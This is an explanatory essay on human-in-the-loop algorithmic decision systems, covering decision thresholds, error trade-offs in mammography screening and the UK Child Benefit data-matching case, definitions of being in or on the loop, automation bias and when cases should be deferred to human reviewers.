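# Human-in-the-loop algorithmic systems and how their design shapes ethical consequences

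## Algorithms and people in decisions with high stakes

In a human-in-the-loop algorithmic system, in the common, broad sense of the term, a computer program and a person share the work of a decision. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, courts to set bail, hospitals to read X-rays, and welfare agencies to pick out claims that might be wrong. The program is an algorithm, a sequence of computational steps that turns inputs into outputs. Some algorithms consist of a few if-then statements and others are large neural networks, but the output usually has a simple form, such as a score (this mammogram rates 8 out of 10 for cancer risk), a label ("possibly living abroad") or a ranking (check these claims first). The output affects someone only when a rule or a person turns it into an action, such as a second appointment or a stopped payment.

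### Prediction and decision

Researchers call the output a prediction, using the word more broadly than in everyday speech. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) defines a prediction as an estimate of any fact that the decision-maker does not know when acting. This includes whether a patient has a disease as well as whether a borrower will repay. The decision is the choice that follows, and it changes somebody's situation. People can score a prediction for accuracy against what turns out to be true, but they have no such standard for a decision, which they judge by its purpose and consequences.

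A threshold, or cut-off on the score, usually turns an algorithm's prediction into a decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) gives the example of bail, where the algorithm produces a risk score for reoffending and the court releases defendants who fall below some level of risk. Even a fully automatic system contains a rule like this, even if no one thought of it as a separate choice.

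Where should the threshold sit? Scantamburlo and colleagues work this out for a bank. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that an applicant repays, $\alpha$ the bank's profit if she does, $\beta$ its loss if she defaults, and $\gamma$ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending brings an expected $p\alpha - (1-p)\beta$ and refusing brings $\gamma$, so a bank that wants the most profit lends whenever

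$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The algorithm supplies only $p$, the applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose the bank gains £10 on a good loan, loses £90 on a bad one and could earn £2 by using the money elsewhere. The threshold is then 92/100, or 92%, and an applicant with an 88% chance of repaying is refused. If the bank raises its interest rate so that a good loan brings £20, the threshold falls to 92/110, about 84%, and the same applicant gets her loan, although her predicted chance of repaying is still 88% (assuming that the higher rate does not itself make her more likely to default).

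Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the whole decision system and never of the prediction model alone, since a system that treats two groups fairly at one threshold may treat them unfairly at another. That seems right about thresholds, but it does not make the model neutral. Its builders chose what to predict and which data to use, and some scholars argue that such choices carry values.

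### Two ways of being wrong

A system that sorts people by whether they have some feature can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system flags who does not have the feature, and a false negative is a person who has the feature but is not flagged.

In breast cancer screening, a false positive means calling back a healthy woman for more tests, and a false negative means sending home a woman with cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one that began with an algorithm. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercially available AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The score determined how many radiologists read them: one for scores of 1 to 9, and two for a score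 of 10.

The AI-supported procedure caught 80.5% of cancers against 73.8% for the standard one, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Most of the misses come to light later as interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) puts them at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. (The trial tested whether the new procedure was no worse, so the lower rate is weaker evidence that it is better. Some interval cancers are also new growths that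 no reader could have seen, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points out.)

These figures work out to roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, of which screening caught between 6 and 7, and about 15 false alarms per 1,000. A woman whom the programme called back was therefore more likely to be healthy than ill, even though the procedure works well by ordinary standards. Healthy women outnumber ill ones by so much that a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than a high detection rate produces detected cancers.

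In the British welfare case, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax office, which pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, matched its records against the Home Office's airline data to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A false positive is a parent living in Britain whom the match marks as gone, and a false negative is a family that has emigrated but still receives the benefit. When HMRC moved from a pilot to a first full rollout in August 2025, it removed an early check against payroll tax records, which would have shown that many of the parents marked as gone were still earning a British wage. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, who received a letter about a 2023 trip to Portugal two years after her family had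 cancelled it because of a serious illness.

The number of false positives among the 23,794 people flagged depends on what one counts. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives over 8,000 genuine, eligible claimants. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that, by HMRC's own count, 17,048 payments (71%) had resumed by the end of December. The lower figure is safer because HMRC reinstated some payments automatically, so a resumed payment does not prove that the claimant was eligible. That figure is still about a third of everyone flagged.

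The scheme did find real errors. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, less than half of the £128 million that HMRC had initially assumed for the year. False negatives are harder to count, because nobody opens an enquiry into a claim that the data match does not flag. They are easier to count in medicine, since a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later.

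Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of skin lesions. A classifier tuned to find more of the cancerous ones will typically flag more harmless ones too. Better information can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In Sweden, the share of cancers caught rose while the share of false alarms stayed the same, and the payroll check that HMRC dropped was also extra information of this kind. Some trade-off always remains, though, and more data will not settle which error is worse. Somebody has to decide that, and the answer depends on the setting. Doctors tend to worry more about missing a cancer than about ordering a needless test, while criminal courts are supposed to treat convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go.

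### Who takes part, and what makes the stakes high

The developer is the person or firm that builds the algorithm, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take nearly the same distinction from the European Union's AI Act, which calls the developer a provider and includes firms that have someone else build the system for them. The reviewer sees the algorithm's output and may accept, change or reject it. The person affected is the one the decision concerns. In the Swedish trial, a company supplied the AI, the screening programme deployed it, radiologists reviewed the images, and the women screened were the people affected.

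One organisation can be both developer and deployer, but the roles are worth distinguishing because their aims and knowledge differ. The developer typically aims at accuracy, while the deployer has another goal, such as profit or fewer wrong payments, and knows things about the setting that the developer does not. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore leave it to the deployer to choose which groups to compare for fairness, which measure to use, and how much of its own benefit to give up for fairness. The developer must give the deployer a sound prediction and the information needed to make those choices. This division may be too simple. In the Child Benefit case, much of the trouble came from the Home Office, which was neither developer nor deployer, and whose records showed people flying out of Britain but failed to show them coming back.

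A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe harm, the harm is hard to reverse, and the person affected has little power to contest it. These conditions can hold to different degrees. HMRC could restore suspended Child Benefit, but back payment does not undo weeks without the money, and claimants reported financial and emotional strain from the sudden loss of income. The decision was also hard to contest because HMRC suspended payments without warning, sent most claimants longer and more complex questionnaires than in the pilot, and handled over 22,500 calls. The National Audit Office reports that when HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension and let them send the evidence online. A false match under the new rules does a family much less harm than it did in 2025, so a deployer can lower the stakes without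 changing the algorithm.

Choosing whom to check is also a decision, even where staff make the final one. In a written answer of October 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government stated that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This statement covers only direct referrals. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Staff then decide what happens to each claim. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so most reviewed claimants go through the process without one being found. That figure covers reviews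 in general, not the model's own selections, so it cannot show whether the model does better or worse than earlier methods.

### Why keep a person involved

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple algorithms often predict better than experts do. Yet people still make most high-stakes decisions. One explanation is that they often have information that the data lack. If so, an organisation needs to know whether adding human judgement improves on the best algorithm it could realistically use alone, not whether the expert or the algorithm is better on average.

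The most obvious reason to involve a person in an algorithmic decision is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to look for fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. The error rate was still high with human review, but the gap is large, and after a class action the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

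A person can also handle unusual cases, in which an algorithm's answer would be reasonable for most people but is wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. The estimate is inaccurate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it. But reviewers may make such corrections too readily, since everyone is unusual in some respect, and a reviewer who adjusts every case loses the benefit of treating like cases alike.

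Respect for the person affected is a different kind of reason for involving a human, because it does not depend on better results. The strong version of this argument holds that letting a machine make a serious decision about someone treats them as an object, and that they are owed a human decision-maker whatever the error rate. The weaker version holds that a human shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening to an objection or considering individual circumstances. This version is easier to defend, but it makes the reviewer's value depend on whether the reviewer listens.

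Someone should be responsible for the result of a high-stakes decision. A physician who has the power, information, judgement and time to reject an algorithm's recommendation can fairly take responsibility for what follows. But an organisation can just as easily blame someone who has none of these. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of such scapegoating and argues that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

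Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including less noble ones such as saving jobs or proving that something has been done. More usefully, they observe that different roles require different powers. A reviewer meant to correct errors must be able to change the outcome. One meant to explain the decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to alter it. Someone meant to absorb blame need only be present. An arrangement can therefore serve one aim and fail another. A benefits officer who meets a claimant, listens and explains a result she cannot change may support the claimant's dignity, but she does not make the decision more accurate. An official who must approve every case, and always does because the machine is usually right, gives the organisation someone to name as responsible but little else. Baum and Laux deny that such an official oversees anything,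 even though no decision can be issued without the official's approval.

We therefore learn little from being told that a process includes a person unless we also know where in the sequence they act and whether the decision takes effect if they do nothing. It also matters what the algorithm's design lets a reviewer see and question, because people readily follow a machine's output. HMRC's payroll check also raises the question of how an organisation finds out that its algorithm is making mistakes and what it then changes. When mistakes still reach people, somebody has to answer for them: the reviewer who let them through, the deployer who arranged the work, or the developer who decided what the reviewer could see.

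## What it means to be in the loop, on the loop or outside it

The "loop" in these phrases comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers say the thermostat closes the loop because signals run from the room to the device and back. In the 1940s they began to treat people as part of such loops. According to *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), the first models of a human operator in a control system, for tanks and aircraft, used the same kinds of equations as models of machines. A gunner who saw that the gun pointed left of the target and turned a handle to correct it was literally in the loop, because the correction depended on him.

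Computers changed the operator's job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the new job, which he called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition, in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and machinery. The term comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general instructions, leaves them to work out the details and gets back a summary.

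An experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, intended for undersea work, let an operator program a robot arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, measured the resistance, and repeated these steps if the nut still held. The computer ran this loop alone, but the operator could stop it or take over the arm at any moment. The operator also had a slower loop, which Sheridan and Hennessy divide into five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. The operator was outside the computer's loop but inside the slower one, so "in the loop" could become ambiguous.

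### The levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated machines. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table below paraphrases the ten levels as given in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) and adds what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

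| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
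| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

Critics complained that the scale doesn't help anyone design a system. Cummings replies that nobody intended it as rigid design criteria, and that it gave engineers a language for comparing designs. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* objects that thinking in levels assumes people lose control as automation increases. A driver who can choose whether to use automated parking has more automation available without losing any control.

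Baum and Laux object for a different reason: they think the person's role changes in kind between level 5 and level 6. Because the scale orders systems by how much authority the machine has, that step looks like one more increment.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux therefore ask what would happen without the person, whatever the person's position in or near a loop. Their definitions concern a decision process $P$ and a human $H$:

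- $H$ is in the loop with respect to $P$ if and only if no run of $P$ can effectively produce a decision without $H$'s contribution.
- $H$ is on the loop with respect to $P$ if and only if every default run of $P$ effectively produces a decision, but there is a possible run in which $H$ intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides what would otherwise be the decision, or $P$ itself.

A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Both definitions also contain a "because" clause, so $H$ has the role because of this causal fact and not, for example, a job title. Baum and Laux call a person in the loop constitutive and compare the role to a gate, since the process waits until the person acts. They call a person on the loop corrective and compare the role to a switch, since the person can redirect a process that would run without them.

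Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm that recommends stopping a payment. At level 5, the payment stops only if an official approves, so the claimant keeps receiving the money if she is off sick. At level 6, the payment stops unless the official objects within two days, so it stops if she is off sick. Her silence has opposite effects at the two levels, even though the algorithm, the recommendation, the screen and her power to refuse may be identical.

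When an office is short of staff, requiring approval before each decision takes effect creates a backlog, while letting decisions take effect unless someone intervenes means that some are never reviewed. Whether requiring approval is safer depends on the decision. Requiring it before a payment is stopped protects claimants from an unreviewed loss, but requiring it before a new award is paid leaves them waiting for money they are owed.

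Some common arrangements fit neither definition as it stands. One is deferral, in which the algorithm decides some cases and passes others to a person. If a bank's algorithm decides the clear applications and sends the doubtful ones to a loan officer, the officer is not in the loop, since the bank issues many decisions without her. She is not on the loop either, because a doubtful application produces no decision by default. The natural fix is to treat clear and doubtful applications as two processes, so that she is a gate for the doubtful ones and has no role in the rest. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of $P$, but this freedom causes problems later.

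The definitions also refer to a particular human, $H$, though it seems best to read $H$ as anyone who fills that person's role. In the Swedish screening trial, the process needed somebody in the radiologist's role, but no single radiologist was indispensable if a colleague could have read the same mammogram.

### Correcting before, during and after

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of correction by when the person on the loop acts. In synchronous correction, a person watches the system as it operates and can intervene before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous correction, someone reviews daily logs or does a weekly audit. This is too late to change the decisions under review, but it can change later ones, for instance through new parameters or retraining. In anticipatory correction, someone sets the system's limits before it runs.

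Their example is a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override the choice, so the driver is on the loop for routing, with synchronous correction. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but if the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range set by law, the driver exercises anticipatory correction over braking. The driver therefore has three roles, and whether there is a human in the loop depends on which of the car's functions is being considered.

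A driver who cannot change the braking settings is outside the loop for emergency braking, because nothing the driver does can change how the brakes act. Aviation research uses "out of the loop" in another sense, for an operator who no longer knows what the system is doing. A pilot can have full authority to take over and still be out of the loop in this sense.

Correction is synchronous if a person can act before the decision takes effect and asynchronous otherwise, regardless of the length of the delay. Baum and Laux therefore count a review as synchronous when the organisation holds decisions back and releases them in a batch after someone has checked them. In that example, the reviewer is a gate by Baum and Laux's own definition only if the batch waits for her. She is a switch if the batch goes out on Friday whether or not anyone has read it.

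If anticipatory correction, or setting limits in advance, counts as being on the loop, then every programmer might count too, because every design choice limits what a system will do later. Baum and Laux reply with three conditions. The limits must apply to a live decision process and be meant for a specific setting, and someone must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is only design. The bank's lending threshold from the previous section passes this test if the bank reviews its loan defaults each quarter and adjusts the threshold, but fails if the threshold is fixed permanently.

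The deployer works within the longer period in which the developer maintains the system. A deployer can therefore be between decisions, inspecting old results and choosing new settings, while the system is still in operation from the developer's point of view. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory correction to matter more for AI agents, which may act too quickly and in too many places for anyone to review individual actions. Anticipatory correction can shape many future decisions, but only synchronous correction can help the person whose case is being decided now.

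### Judging independently of the system or through it

Two people with the same causal role may still form their judgements in different ways. Baum and Laux call the relation between person and machine complementary when each forms a judgement separately and the two judgements are then combined. They call it hybrid when the person's judgement depends on how the machine represents the situation. To tell the two apart, they ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement independently.

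They combine this distinction with the causal one and give four cases. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside her own legal reasoning is in the loop, and the relation is complementary. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display is also in the loop, but the relation is hybrid because the display shows tissue boundaries and risk zones the surgeon could not otherwise perceive. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, and steps in when her own assessment calls for it, is on the loop, and the relation is complementary.

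In the remaining case, a clinician supervises a system that monitors intensive-care patients and raises alerts automatically. The clinician can override the system's priorities, and so is on the loop. But after long use, the clinician has absorbed the system's picture of what a deteriorating patient looks like, and relies on it even when overruling an alert. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious, because supervision is valuable only if the supervisor can assess the system with at least some independence from it.

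This warning is useful, but the test behind it counts cases as complementary too readily. The judge could in principle reach her view without the score, but she may not do so once she has seen it. Experiments suggest that risk scores can change people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. The warehouse operator's case is also unclear because, as Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out in 1984, a supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. If the dashboard leaves out a stalled robot, the operator can't reason about it independently unless a camera happens to show it. Baum and Laux do allow that the distinction comes in degrees. For an organisation that wants a real check, what the reviewer concluded before she saw the output, if anything, matters more than what she could have concluded alone.

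A related problem arises when one person is both gate and switch. In the car, the driver must choose the destination and take over if the automation malfunctions. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, though not a contradiction. Someone whose work keeps a process moving knows it well, but may for that reason lack the distance to judge it.

They suggest two remedies. An organisation can add layers of supervision, with other people looking for patterns across many decisions or checking that the process follows the rules. It can also have the system show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Neither removes the conflict. The first looks more robust because it doesn't rely on the operator noticing her own bias, but it usually happens after the decision, so it helps later cases more than the present one.

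### Hard cases

Baum and Laux are explicit that a mandatory sign-off puts an official in the loop even if she approves every recommendation out of habit, because nothing takes effect without her approval. I think this is the right result for a causal definition. Whether the process needs her approval depends on how the organisation built it, and anyone can check by seeing what happens when she is away. If the definition also required her to think before approving, her role would change from one case to the next depending on how tired she was.

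A watchful person who never intervenes is harder to classify. If decisions don't need her approval, her watching has no causal effect on the ones she lets through. Baum and Laux maintain that it still has a point, because she vouches for the output and would have stopped any defective decision. But that second claim is about something that did not happen, and an alert watcher who finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep. Such a lapse is plausible, since Cummings notes that people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

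The definition of being on the loop does not distinguish between these two watchers, because it requires only that the person intervene in some possible run. Michigan's fraud system, described in the previous section, charged people who did not answer a questionnaire. If a reply could have stopped the charge, then even the accused who never saw the questionnaire were on the loop. They were not supervising the system, however. Baum and Laux define a human overseer separately, as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They class oversight as a special form of being on the loop, and the European Union's AI Act requires this form for high-risk systems.

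Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and a bank's loan officer decides whether to lend. The officer has to sign every loan, but in practice refuses almost everyone with a low score. The officer is a gate if $P$ is the granting of the loan, but there may be no human in the loop if $P$ is the production of the score. Baum and Laux apply their definitions to scores and recommendations as well as to final decisions, and they mention the SCHUFA ruling, in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. But their definitions don't specify which process to examine, so a bank that wants to advertise human involvement can choose the description that includes the officer.

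One could fix $P$ by starting from the person affected and including everything up to the point where her situation changes. That would stop the bank from choosing a convenient boundary, but it wouldn't show that the score settles the matter, because the officer is still necessary for every loan. To show that, one has to compare applicants with the same score and see whether the officer ever treats them differently, and why. Baum and Laux's definition of being in the loop captures only whether a human is necessary to the process, not whether that human influences the outcome.

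### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would prefer to drop the loop metaphor, at least for the systems that organisations now use to make decisions, because they argue that it confuses control with information. In a control loop, sensors send in readings, instructions go back to the machinery, and some action normally follows. When a friend keeps you in the loop about her wedding plans, you receive information and normally do nothing. A supplier who promises a "human in the loop" can therefore suggest that a person controls the system when that person is only kept informed.

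Their main argument is that a decision system has no return path. In Sheridan's undersea machines, an instruction moved the arm, and sensors then registered the result. A decision system draws information from many places but does not routinely report the decision back to them. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, it does not tell the employer who confirmed the applicant's salary.

Wilson and colleagues do accept the word "loop" for interactive machine learning, in which people give feedback and the algorithm improves with each round. They add that such systems are nowhere near deployment where the consequences are serious, and that nobody designed their learning loops to provide oversight. Some writers speak instead of "computers in the loop" to put people at the centre. Wilson and colleagues think this doesn't help either, because it still implies a loop and reduces many questions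 (who sees what, in which order, and with what power to act) to one.

They call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" presents a system in the best light and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask whether it refers to learning or to decision-making, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

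I find the argument about the return path convincing for a single decision but too strong for a system over time, because asynchronous correction is also a return path. If a bank studies which borrowers defaulted and adjusts its lending threshold, the results of old decisions shape new ones. However, the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. So a deployed decision system can contain a loop, but somebody has to build it, and it may feed back only some of the mistakes.

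Baum and Laux criticise the loop metaphor themselves and hardly need it, since their definitions would work just as well if they spoke only of gates and switches. They also answer the charge of vagueness, because a supplier that uses the terms as they define them commits itself to a checkable claim about what happens when the person does nothing.

They do much less against humanwashing. A firm whose staff approve each recommendation in two seconds has a human in the loop in the strictest sense, and can now cite a careful definition to support that claim. Baum and Laux rely on their definition of an overseer to expose such a firm, because it requires the person to substantially reduce risk. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define, since there is no agreed standard for "safe enough".

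This brings them close to asking, as Wilson and colleagues want people to, what evidence there is of an effect. The obvious evidence is how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations, but that rate is ambiguous. A low rate may mean that the algorithm is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, and a high rate may mean that they are correcting it carefully or interfering needlessly. To tell these apart, the deployer needs to know which of the algorithm's outputs were wrong.

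## How an algorithm's design helps or hinders its reviewer

Researchers can tell careful reviewers from inattentive ones in an experiment by deciding in advance which outputs will be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, in a study reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?* The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

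This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Here that evidence was the mammogram. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens in a clinic, because a real product makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient depended on the answers given in the experiment.

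Reviewers can also make mistakes when the system flags nothing. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) separates errors of commission, in which people follow a system without considering contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice its mistakes. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study relevant to errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

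Wrong advice may mislead people as much from a person as from a machine. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People also ignore good advice, so a design that only makes reviewers more suspicious won't necessarily help. Reviewers need to accept the right outputs as well as reject the wrong ones.

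### Why a person and an algorithm can do worse than one of them alone

In 2019, Green and Chen ran early experiments on how an algorithm's design affects its reviewer. In the first, they built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, 29.8% of whom failed to appear in court or were arrested again. Then 554 online workers each estimated this risk for 25 defendants, with a randomly selected group seeing the score. Those who saw it still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They also judged their own work poorly, as the more confident participants tended to perform worse.

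To measure how much the score moved people, Green and Chen compared three numbers for each defendant: the average estimate $c$ from people who did not see the score, the average estimate $t$ from people who did, and the score's own prediction $s$. The score's influence is then

$$I = \frac{t - c}{s - c}.$$

The score's influence is how far people move from their own estimate toward the score. If they estimate a 30% risk unaided and 40% after seeing a score of 50%, the influence is one half. When the score suggested a higher risk, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was black. The score did not use race, but the participants knew each defendant's race, as judges do. A fairness test of the model alone would have missed both effects.

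Later that year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the score and structuring the task, for loans as well as bail. People predicted better with almost every version than they did unaided. But no version got them to adjust their reliance to how well the score performed, and racially biased responses appeared in all of them. The participants in both studies were lay people, so judges and loan officers may behave differently.

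Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of over a hundred studies and found a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues report that, on average, combinations did significantly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combining the two hurt performance in tasks that involved a decision but improved it in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also tended to gain where the human was stronger and to lose where the AI was stronger.

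That last result looks odd, but some arithmetic makes it less so. Take a yes-or-no decision in which an algorithm is right with probability $a$. The reviewer rejects a share $w$ of its wrong outputs, which corrects them, and a share $v$ of its right outputs, which spoils them. The combination is right with probability $a(1-v) + (1-a)w$, and this exceeds $a$ only if

$$\frac{w}{v} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

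When an algorithm is right 90% of the time, a reviewer prevents more errors than they introduce only if they are more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. When it is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally bad, a reviewer whose ability to spot errors stays the same can therefore go from helping to harming as the algorithm improves.

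The meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. It compares the human and algorithm together with whichever is better alone, and that standard rises as the model improves. Suppose an algorithm's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, and the accuracy of the reviewed decisions rises from 82% to 90%. Reviewed decisions are now less accurate than the algorithm alone, when before they were more accurate, yet fewer people suffer a wrong decision. That is a reason to ask whether the review is worth having, but not to prefer the old model.

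The accuracy that matters in the inequality is the algorithm's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy. An organisation can therefore make its reviewers more useful by choosing their cases well.

### Which cases reach a person

Deferral, in which the algorithm passes only some cases to a person, is one way to choose what the person reviews. Suppose a benefits office's algorithm estimates the probability $p$ that a claimant is no longer eligible. Stopping the payments of an eligible claimant costs $C_{FP}$, and continuing to pay an ineligible one costs $C_{FN}$. If the office stops the payments automatically, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If it continues them automatically, the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$.

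A reviewer costs something too. Let $E$ be the expected cost of the reviewer's errors and $R$ the cost of the time spent. Without a reviewer, the office would choose the cheaper of its two automatic options, so it should pass on a case only when even the cheaper one costs more than a review:

$$\min\{(1-p)\,C_{FP},\; p\,C_{FN}\} > E + R.$$

If $E$ is the same for every case, this gives a band of probabilities in which a person should decide:

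$$\frac{E+R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{E+R}{C_{FP}}.$$

Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does £1,000 of harm, wrongly continuing one does £250, and a review costs £50 on average, £30 from the reviewer's mistakes and £20 for their time. A person should then review every case where the probability that the payment should be stopped is between 20% and 95%. The upper limit is so high because a wrong stop does four times the harm of a wrong payment, so the office needs to be much more certain before it stops a payment automatically. If the total cost of a review rises to £200, the two limits meet at 80% and no case is worth sending to a reviewer.

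A reviewer who always does what the algorithm would have done makes exactly the same mistakes, so $E$ equals the left-hand side of the first inequality and review is never worthwhile under the rule. Automation bias reduces the benefit of deferral and, in this extreme case, eliminates it, even though the review still takes effort.

A real office would have trouble estimating some of these quantities. The rule relies on $p$ being accurate, but bad data can lead an algorithm to give a wrong answer with high confidence. With records like those in the Child Benefit case, an algorithm might classify a family as certain to have emigrated because their return flight was missing, and the case would never reach a reviewer. $E$ also varies from case to case. A physician's judgement is especially valuable for the patient who refuses blood transfusions, but a rule based only on the algorithm's confidence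 would not refer that patient for review if the confidence was high.

Setting the costs also involves a judgement about how to treat people. With the figures above, the office would stop some payments automatically when there was almost a 5% chance that the claimant was eligible. Anyone who thinks claimants are owed a human decision before they lose their income will not accept a financial calculation as grounds for this. They would require a person to approve every stop, and would use the formula only to decide which cases to leave alone.

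Many organisations use a simpler method than deferral, in which reviewers check only the cases the algorithm flags. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases, of which 200 involve a real error. Its algorithm detects 90% of these and also flags 5% of the other 9,800 cases, producing 180 true flags and 490 false ones. The algorithm is right about almost 95% of all cases but only about 27% of the cases it flags.

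The table compares two reviewers who work through the 670 flags. For simplicity, neither of them mistakenly clears a true flag.

| | Reviewer who clears 80% of false flags | Reviewer who clears 10% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 392 of 670 (59%) | 49 of 670 (7%) |
| True cases acted on | 180 | 180 |
| People wrongly acted on | 98 | 441 |
| Share of actions that are right | 65% | 29% |
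| True cases that neither reviewer sees | 20 | 20 |

The same algorithm harms more than four times as many people with the second reviewer as with the first. The better reviewer also disagrees with the algorithm most of the time, because a good reviewer has to reject many flags when the feature is rare. A manager who looked only at the algorithm's 95% accuracy might mistake this for stubbornness.

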